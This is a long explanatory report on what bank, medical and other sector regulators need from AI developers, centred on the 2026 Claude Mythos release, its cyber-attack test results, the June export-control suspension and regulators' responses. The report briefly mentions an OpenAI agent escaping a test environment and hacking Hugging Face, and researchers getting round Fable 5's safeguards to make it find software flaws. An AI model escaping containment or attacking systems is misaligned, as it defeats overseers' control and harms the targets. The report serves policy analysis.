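# What financial, health and infrastructure regulators need from AI developers to judge their sectors' exposure

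## What does a sector regulator need to know about AI, and who holds the facts?

A sector regulator is a public authority that oversees one part of the economy. The Bank of England supervises British banks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical products, and other agencies oversee electricity, water and telecoms. Each has the legal power to question the managers of the firms it supervises, read their records, order repairs or keep a product off the market. Many of those firms now use general-purpose AI models that outside companies trained, and people who use such models can attack any of them. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the models and decide who may use them.

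A sector's exposure is the harm it would suffer from AI, whether through its own use of AI or through others using AI against it. To judge exposure, a regulator needs facts from both the sector's firms and AI developers. A bank knows which of its departments use a model and how long they could manage without it. It does not know how many other banks use the same model, what the developer's unreleased models can do, or when the model it relies on will change. The developer knows much of this, but the bank's regulator usually has no power to demand it.

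### Where a regulator's authority stops

Bank supervisors have authority over firms that hold a banking licence, and medical regulators have authority over products that manufacturers want to sell. Training an AI model does not give either regulator authority over the developer. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers on digital health, explains that foundation models, which can serve many different tasks, are generally not medical devices in law. When a manufacturer puts one inside a diagnostic product, the FDA oversees the product. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's safety but may struggle to find out how the developer designed the model or what data went into it.

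Financial authorities have the same trouble. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate, asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international body. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that respondents found it hard to monitor AI providers outside financial supervision. Most rely on surveys of financial firms, which generally leave out the AI providers. Much of what a financial authority learns about a model therefore comes from the firms that use it, and fewer than half of the respondents collect such data at least once a year.

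The pattern extends well beyond finance and medicine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The duties in those rules fall on those who deploy, buy or distribute AI, and on firms already regulated for other reasons. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it describes regulators who must deal with models made abroad, as most of the world's regulators must. The EU's AI Act does bind developers, but the European Commission enforces those duties, and they give bank supervisors no power over developers.

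A regulator can still require a supervised firm to obtain facts from its supplier, though this works only as far as the supplier will accept the contract term. It can also ask the developer. The FSB cannot summon AI developers, but it "welcomes" those who want to engage with it, Figueiredo and Gerace (2026) reported in May in *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*. The FDA has suggested a voluntary scheme under which developers would file confidential information about their models. It also asked the industry what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

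*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that a developer uses only in-house. To establish that the law applies to such a model, a regulator must know what the model can do and how the developer uses it, but the regulator cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has established that the law applies.

### AI inside the sector and AI against it

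A sector can be harmed by its own use of AI. A model may give a wrong answer about a loan or a dose, the service may go down for a day, or the developer may change the model and make a working product behave differently. A sector can also be harmed by outsiders who use AI, such as an attacker who uses a model to find flaws in a bank's software or a fraudster who uses one to create a fake customer.

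A census of the sector's own AI use misses the second channel, attacks by outsiders using AI, because the attacker's model is not in any supervised firm's inventory. A small bank that uses no AI would have nothing to report, but it may be among the most exposed. It runs the same operating systems and open-source components as its larger neighbours and has less money to defend them. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, expects AI to let attackers who could not previously run advanced operations do so on a fairly low budget. It expects the burden to fall hardest on institutions with few specialists.

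Counting attacks would help, and the FSB suggests that authorities do so. But a count covers only attacks that have already happened, and the FSB's members already find it hard to pick out the AI-related cases in their general incident data. The FSB's own guidance also separates the risks of firms' AI use from those of frontier models. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB noted that it had not developed these practices to address the risks of frontier models, though some would help. The FSB published the final version on 15 October.

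The channels can also cross: an intruder who breaks into a model provider harms banks through a service that they chose to buy.

### The five parts of exposure

A sector's exposure depends on what the model can do, who relies on it, how weak the sector's defences are, how many firms would fail together, and how fast they would recover. A regulator needs some idea of all five, since strength in one can offset weakness in another. For example, banks are less exposed to a model that can break into corporate networks if they have already fixed the vulnerabilities it would exploit. Even a mediocre model can cause serious exposure if every hospital in a region relies on it and none has a fallback.

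Testers have made the most progress in measuring AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. The ESRB reported that by July 2026 the newest models could finish every step on the same budget, but it also concedes that data on real-world use are limited. Completing the simulation is strong evidence of what a model can do on that network, but someone still has to work out what the result means for a bank's network.

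Firms can depend on the AI models used within their sector, and also on systems that a model used from outside can break, such as an operating system or a payment service. A firm can depend heavily on such systems without having heard of the model. Regulators have figures mainly for the first kind of dependence. In a British survey that the FSB cites, third parties implemented 33% of the AI uses in financial services in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier, and the top three model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports another survey, in which 69% of all respondents, and 76% of those in industry, relied on OpenAI.

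Such numbers are less reliable than they look because firms classify models differently. The FSB found that some firms count a bought-in model they have since modified as "third-party", while others count it as "internally developed". The numbers also don't show how important each use is. British firms rated only about 16% of their third-party uses as highly material.

Defences are weak largely because repairs take time. By convention, someone who finds a serious software flaw often gives the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before publishing, and attackers then used to need more time to write a working exploit. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly shorten the whole sequence to well under a day, partly because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw. The ESRB also notes that regulators' own rules may slow an urgent repair, because they require financial firms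 to test and validate changes before installing them.

Joint failure needs no attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, cost the Fortune 500 more than $5 billion by the estimates that the ESRB quotes. EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, which ought to reveal common dependencies, but the register may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source code underneath, and some firms are exempt. (Turning shared dependence into an estimate of loss is a job for stress tests.)

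A firm's recovery depends on its fallbacks and on whether it could switch to another model. The FSB found little evidence that authorities examine firms' ability to switch in any depth. This has since become more pressing. In August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called on financial institutions to make sure that they could respond and recover and that their critical suppliers were resilient.

| Part of exposure | AI developer | Cloud provider | Supervised firm | Sector regulator |
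|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Test results, including for unreleased models | Little | Results on its own tasks | What others publish or pass on |
| Who depends on it | Direct customers and their usage | Customers who reach the model through its platform | Its own contracts and uses | Survey answers and supplier registers |
| How weak defences are | Flaws its models have found in common software | Flaws in its own systems | Old systems, unpatched software, repair times | Examination findings, incident reports |
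| How many firms fail together | Customers on the same model version | Customers on the same infrastructure | Its own part only | A sector-wide view, if it can combine the rest |
| How fast they recover | Time to restore or replace a model | Time to restore hosting | Fallbacks and how well they worked in tests | Results of exercises across firms |

A regulator can use its existing powers to learn a good deal about defences and recovery, but it learns about AI capability mostly second-hand. Joint failure is hard to assess for a different reason. The developer and the cloud provider each see their own customers across every industry, and neither has a reason to identify which customers are banks that depend on each other.

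### What only the developer can supply

Regulators need six kinds of fact that firms, cloud companies and examiners cannot fully provide: capability test results, release dates, use by sector, planned changes and withdrawals, incidents, and how well safeguards work. Each bears on a decision that regulators make. Others hold parts of some of these facts, but only the developer has the full set.

Test results can help a regulator decide whether to warn firms. On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury told financial firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. Their reason, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises it, was that frontier models were a "step-change in capability". Regulators could not have learned this by examining banks. According to Notice & Comment,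 a blog on regulation, officials in Washington had learned of one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from a private briefing by the company. Government testers can produce their own results, but before a model is released they need the developer to give them access.

A warning also needs to include the model's expected release date. Claudia Buch, the European Central Bank's chief bank supervisor, has urged banks to prioritize internet-facing systems as a short-term effort, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. How much time they have depends on when models with the relevant skills become public and who gets access before then. A supervisor that knew a release was six weeks away could order faster repairs to the most exposed systems and let firms postpone other work. Without the date, it would have to guess or keep every firm on alert.

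Figures on AI use by sector would help a regulator decide which suppliers to watch closely and which firms to examine first. The developer has only some of this information. It knows who pays it directly, but it may not know about a hospital that buys a scheduling tool from a software company, which in turn buys the model through a cloud platform.

A regulator needs to know about planned changes to a model so that it can decide whether firms must test again before they continue using it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), drawing on the FDA's latest discussion paper, notes that changes affecting medical products may start with the AI developer rather than the manufacturer. A regulator also needs to know about withdrawals so that it can order firms to keep a fallback ready. The ESRB noted that by July 2026 Anthropic had suspended access to its newest cyber-capable models for all customers, citing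 US export controls. The institutions that had been using those models to find flaws in their own systems lost the tool.

Incident reports from the developer let a regulator tell whether a fault affects one firm or many. A bank that reports a strange failure can't see whether other firms have had it too. If the developer has logged the same failure at two hundred customers, the regulator should alert the sector that day. If not, it can leave the bank to fix the problem.

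A regulator also needs to know how well safeguards work, meaning the refusals, filters and customer checks meant to keep attackers from using a dangerous capability. If they work, fewer attackers can use the capability and the regulator can give firms longer to prepare, but if people routinely get round them, the regulator should treat the capability as available to anyone. The developer sees both the failed and the successful attempts to get round them.

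Other writers have drawn up similar lists for other purposes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use in-house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the things that developers know and policymakers do not. It accepts that companies have legitimate reasons, including security and competition, to withhold some of this. Most of the decisions above require results and dates, which are easier to share than the data or the model itself. Medicine is the most likely exception, because the FDA worries that the make-up of the training data can bias a device in ways its manufacturer cannot detect.

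### One model behind many hospital products

Suppose hospitals buy three products from three manufacturers, all built on one developer's model. The first helps pathologists find tumour tissue on biopsy images. The second is a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. The FDA uses these first two to illustrate how different tools could share a foundation model. The third writes requests to insurers for approval of treatment. Because this work is administrative, the product is probably not a medical device.

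The regulator has a file on each of the first two, under the manufacturer's name, but none on the third. In the United States, the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. The agency's public list is organised by product, and in the July 2025 version the FDA said only that it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

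Now the developer updates the model, and the new version handles one rare tumour badly. Some hospitals complain about the image tool and others about the chatbot. Each manufacturer searches its own software for the fault. The regulator receives a few reports about each product, with nothing to connect them, and records two minor problems. The hospitals are no better placed to spot the link. *When is AI “just another innovation”?* points out that a health organisation may have little ability to inspect a system when vendors control its updates and monitoring.

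The regulator could have got part of the answer without the developer. Manufacturers know which model they bought, so the regulator could have asked them for its name and version when reviewing their products. With only that information, it could have connected the complaints and warned the users of both devices. It could have learned what to warn them about from notice of the update and the developer's test results from before and after it, but the manufacturers may never have received either. The regulator would not know which hospitals use the insurance tool, because nobody has to tell the regulator.

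## What did financial authorities lack when Claude Mythos appeared in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before models of similar ability became widely available. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

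Financial authorities learned within days that a model like Claude Mythos could do great harm in the wrong hands, but few could tell how much harm it could do to the banks they supervised. To judge that, supervisors needed time with the model, test results from networks with working defences, or a list of the flaws the model had found in software that banks run. Over the next five months, the authorities pressed for access and briefings, and finally for governments to be involved in how developers release such models. US institutions usually got access first.

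### April in Washington and London

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Anthropic had already discussed the model with US officials before its release.

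Even so, the Fed's supervisors still had much to learn on 1 May, when Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that it would consider its approach "as we learn more about this tool". She added that banks of all sizes were worried about access. The April meeting had included only banks that regulators class as systemically important.

The British government had its own test results because Anthropic had let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) try the model. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), used those results in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* to warn companies that AI could now do hacking work that had required rare expertise. British banks still couldn't run the model on their own systems. At the end of May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said the banks had not yet worked out access. AISI could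 describe what Mythos did on a simulated network, but a bank would have to run the model on its own code to learn which flaws Mythos would find there.

Mythos dominated the International Monetary Fund (IMF) spring meetings in Washington that same week, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Finance ministers and central bankers had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict, private credit and government debt. Bailey said regulators would have to evaluate the threat quickly. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said she knew of no governance framework for such models. Most European regulators had not been able to test Mythos, and some said they had not been kept informed.

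In *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) reported that several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution with access to Mythos. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed that they had access, and a source said Citigroup did too. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained a commercial advantage.

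Not everybody was alarmed. Three European supervisory sources told Sims and colleagues that supervisors were not yet overly concerned and were assessing the model through their existing cyber-resilience processes. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that the model was causing no panic there and that he thought it right to limit access for the time being. Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem saw no immediate attack or crisis. The Record reported that some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, thought early claims risked overstating the immediate threat. The calmer supervisors may well have been right about the immediate danger, since nobody had reported an attack on a bank using Mythos. But most of them had not seen the model, so they can hardly have based their view on trying it. They could still ask banks whether they were ready, and the ECB did so.

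### What the Financial Stability Board could collect

Financial Stability Board representatives discussed Mythos in Washington on 15 April, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. The board then began gathering information from its members, which it planned to circulate. Macklem, who heads its main risk-monitoring committee, said in Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* that the aim was for everybody to work "with the right information".

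This could spread knowledge that a few members already had, but it could produce little new knowledge while most members had no access to the model, so Bailey also went to the developer. On 18 May, citing the Financial Times, the Reuters reporters Palyekar and Parashuraman wrote that Anthropic would brief FSB members, including leading finance ministries and central banks, on weaknesses in the global financial system that Mythos had identified. This came closer to what supervisors needed than anything Anthropic had published, since none of the examples in its April announcement dealt specifically with a financial institution. The reports establish that Anthropic agreed to the briefing, but not what it told the members or whether it named particular flaws. The FSB's general invitation to AI developers, which Figueiredo and Gerace reported, came two days later.

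| Authority | What it sought | What it obtained | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Precautions by the largest banks | Discussions between Anthropic and US officials about the model's abilities | Before 7 April |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access for testing | An early version of the model, then a stronger one | By 15 April, then by 13 May |
| Bank of Canada | Discussion of the risks with major banks and financial firms | A meeting with them | 10 April |
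| ECB and other European supervisors | Banks' accounts of their readiness, and a chance to test the model | Contact with banks, but no model for most supervisors | April |
| FSB | Members' information and a briefing from Anthropic | Information from members, and Anthropic's agreement to brief them | From April, then May |
| ESRB | Timely EU access to new models | No assurance of early access | As of July |

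When the FSB's members met in London on 1 June, they were also concerned about how banks would patch their systems. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the board said patching was important but that rushed or badly executed patches could add to the problem. A supervisor that tells every bank to hurry may therefore cause some of the outages it is trying to prevent. To set a sensible pace, it would need to know how soon attackers were likely to have comparable tools.

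### What the tests could and could not tell a bank supervisor

Much of the authorities' public evidence came from AISI. Its main test was the 32-step simulated attack, on which models from the end of 2025 had averaged about 11 steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

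AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos finished the attack on the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed the attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done.

When the ESRB wrote in July that the newest models could complete every step, this meant that they could do so on some attempts. Occasional success is still dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. In AISI's simulation, the model could retry freely because the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms had no consequences. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether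 it would succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks have monitoring and response teams, so their supervisors most needed to know how the model would perform against such defences. AISI did not have that result, but said it would build tests with defences in place.

Authorities also needed to know which version of the model had been tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. The results AISI published in May match the stronger version, so the British ministers' letter of 15 April appears to have relied on tests of a weaker model than the one JPMorgan was already using. A supervisor that had read only the first results would have underestimated the model already in use, and could not have noticed unless someone told it which version AISI had tested.

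The research group Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence on 11 June. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting one, which means turning it into a working attack. Much of the April discussion had treated these two skills as one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests for exploiting flaws into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

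The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have caused the rise, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had spent as much. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Mythos's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

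This distinction affects what a supervisor should do. If older models can already find most flaws, banks without Mythos and attackers can both start looking today. If Mythos is much better at exploiting flaws, the time between discovery and a usable attack gets shorter, and how quickly a bank repairs flaws matters more than whether it has access to Mythos. In April, the ministers and central bankers in Washington had no such analysis, only Anthropic's announcement, AISI's first results and whatever the company had told officials in private.

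### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

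Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same flaws, and that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported a fair criticism from one security researcher, who said that a company which describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

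The Commerce Department eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

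The US attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or if circumstances change.

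Anthropic's own account of its commitments is more detailed. The company says it will give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It will also tell these partners about significant ways to bypass its safeguards, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.

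These are several of the facts a bank supervisor needs, but the commitments are to the US government. Anthropic had worked with the Treasury, among other departments, in the preceding weeks, so some of the information may reach US financial regulators. The ECB and the Bank of England would have to get it from the US government or make their own arrangements.

### Why losing access is itself an exposure

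A bank that uses a model to search its systems for flaws will have a backlog of repairs. If it loses access to the model, the unrepaired flaws remain, and the bank can no longer use the model to find others or check its repairs. Attackers are unaffected unless they were using the same model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal of Mythos weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

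US restrictions also don't keep comparable tools away from attackers for long. In AISI's cyber tests, a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. A foreign bank that loses access to a restricted model for half a year may therefore face attackers who have a comparable one.

The damage in June was probably modest because Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, and hardly any bank could have built an important process around it in that time. The same order a year later, against a model that banks had been using for months to answer customers and check payments, would do more damage.

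A duty on developers to give notice would not have helped either, because Anthropic itself learned of the order on the day it took effect. Switching to another US developer might not have helped, since OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request later that month. Both companies answered to the US government, whose power over access some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". A supervisor outside the United States can't expect advance warning of such a decision, so it has to find out whether banks could manage without the model.

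### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The ESRB adopted a formal warning on 25 June, while the suspension was still in force for everyone. It published the warning on 7 July, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The ESRB had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March, but by June the rating was "severe", according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026) by the MFSA, Malta's financial regulator.

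The accompanying report explains how trouble at individual banks could become a problem for the whole financial system. Banks normally rank software flaws by severity and likely damage, repair the worst first and leave the others for later. This works while serious flaws are rare. If AI models find many at once, each still needs its own assessment, and the ranking no longer helps much in deciding what to repair first. A bank must then either install repairs before testing them properly, which may cause an outage, or leave known flaws unrepaired. Lesser flaws wait longer, and attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack.

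Most banks also run much the same software. The ESRB points out that financial stability has so far relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. A flaw in a common product could lead to many successful attacks within a few days. The ESRB is most worried about payment and settlement systems, since banks have few substitutes for them. It expects the models to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, but defenders more in the long run.

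The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026) identifies four areas of strain: the time available for repairs, the capability of defenders, concentration among a few providers, and the capability of the authorities themselves. It says that authorities will have to adjust their expectations, stress tests and preparations as the models develop, and that no fully effective framework yet exists for containing the risk.

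The ESRB also describes inequalities between attackers and defenders, between well-resourced institutions and others, and between countries. On the last of these, the ESRB says developers first gave access mainly to US institutions, then to a few other jurisdictions, none of them in the EU. They later gave access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state, and then Anthropic withdrew its latest models. The ESRB calls for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models. It warns that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the single market in finance.

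The ESRB's remedy, wider access, involves a trade-off that its warning doesn't resolve. The ESRB expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open release. Giving another institution access creates another place from which a model could leak, or at least another account that could be stolen. But if access stays narrow, the small banks that the ESRB considers most vulnerable will be among the last to get it.

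The ESRB also relied on published material for the models' abilities, and reproduced AISI's chart from May. It gave no probabilities for its three scenarios. Its report, dated July 2026, describes Anthropic's latest models as restricted to US nationals, although the US government had lifted the controls on 30 June. European Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on that date, so the ESRB's complaint about access had some basis. But a bank reading the report would not have learned that Fable 5 was available again.

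### The FSB chair's letter to the G20

In April Bailey was undecided about rules for the technology. He said that regulators who acted too early might miss the target or distort its development, while those who acted too late might lose control. But in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August, he called on jurisdictions to "take appropriate steps" to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models, and to treat this as a priority (FSB, 2026).

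In the meantime, besides the suspension in June, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He repeated the FSB's concern that faster repairs could disrupt banks if testing couldn't keep up. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) lists among his priorities for financial firms the ability to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal" (empty machines) after a serious attack.

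That advice suits a supervisor who doesn't know what the next model will be able to do, because a bank that can rebuild from nothing is safer whichever flaw an attacker uses. The request about releases is harder to carry out because finance ministers and central bankers seldom control how an AI company releases a model, and most G20 members have no frontier developer within their borders. The FSB said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

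## What can financial regulators demand now, and from whom?

Financial regulators can demand a great deal from a bank but very little from an AI developer. They can make a bank answer questions about its models, produce its contracts or stop using a tool. In the EU and Britain they can also question a technology supplier directly, but usually only after an authority has designated it as critical to the financial system. The first lists of designated companies include the large cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the US, a 1962 law that Congress wrote with bookkeeping in mind lets bank regulators examine a supplier without designating it.

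### What examiners ask banks

US examiners raise AI during routine bank examinations. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, in June 2026, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were asking whether banks could shut down their AI systems if necessary. They also asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own security standards. The supervisors reportedly only wanted to understand how banks use AI, but an examiner who finds a weakness can require the bank to fix it, so most banks will take the questions seriously.

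*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October US regulators were asking banks whether they deployed Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision) in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank knows which models it licenses itself but may not know which models are in the software it buys, because a software company could build on a Chinese open-weight model without telling its customers.

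Such questions reveal nothing about the models attackers use. That same month, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published a playbook that lists questions examiners may ask and documents they may request, and gives tiers for sorting AI uses by risk (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). If examiners asked hundreds of banks the same questions, the agencies could compare the answers and see which vendors and models recur across banks, something no single bank could tell them.

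Federal examiners have less guidance to work from when they ask about AI agents. The federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance in 2026, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In April they said they would ask the industry how banks use generative and agentic AI.

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter dated 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the heads of the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly to submit written plans by 31 October. Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources and deadlines for them, and who was responsible. Banks had to explain how they would patch flaws faster and detect intruders sooner, and whether their checks on suppliers were still good enough. The ECB also told them to fix without delay the weaknesses its inspectors had already found, including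 those from a 2024 stress test of cyber resilience.

The ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up the banks' staff, it postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire, one of its regular sources of data, from September 2026 to February 2027.

The ECB should learn a good deal from the plans about defences and recovery, but much less about AI models. Its letter is mostly about banks' own systems. On suppliers, the ECB wants banks to know whether those companies are ready to patch faster, and it reminds banks that they are fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology. A bank is therefore responsible for a supplier's weaknesses even if the supplier won't describe them.

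### The European Union's register and its overseers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Firms must mark the contracts that support a critical or important function, such as payments, and give the register to their supervisor on request. Authorities can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share.

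A bank that pays an AI developer directly must list that contract. If it reaches the same model through a software vendor, it must list the vendor, but it has to list companies further down the chain only if they underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. This helps explain why the ESRB says the register may miss deeper dependencies. The bank must also know what AI it is using, which the ESRB's June warning describes as a challenge in itself because AI appears in customer interfaces, internal agents and links with third parties.

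DORA also requires contracts for services that support a critical or important function to let both the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. In principle, a supervisor can therefore inspect and audit an AI developer that regulators have not designated, provided that a bank buys the model directly from the developer and uses it for such a function.

Designating a provider as critical gives the authorities powers over it that don't depend on its contracts with banks. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which providers are critical by considering how many important firms rely on a provider, what they use it for and how easily they could replace it. One of the three then becomes the provider's Lead Overseer. It can inspect the provider's premises and demand contracts, security audits, incident reports and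 information about the provider's subcontractors. Outside the EU, it can inspect only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities don't object, which matters because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

If a designated provider refuses to supply information or allow an inspection, the Lead Overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. The total is less than two days' turnover, which a large technology company could afford, though the publicity might concern it more. The Lead Overseer cannot use these fines to enforce its recommendations on how the provider should run its systems. If a provider ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

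The European authorities had designated 19 providers by July 2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. Their November 2025 list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities revise the list yearly, so they could add either company.

The overseers have begun to ask the designated companies about AI. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a joint statement the European Supervisory Authorities issued on 31 July, reports that the authorities asked relevant providers how they identify the new risks and what they have done about them. The authorities used the answers to set priorities for 2027, when they expect their examinations to cover these threats.

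### Britain's critical third parties

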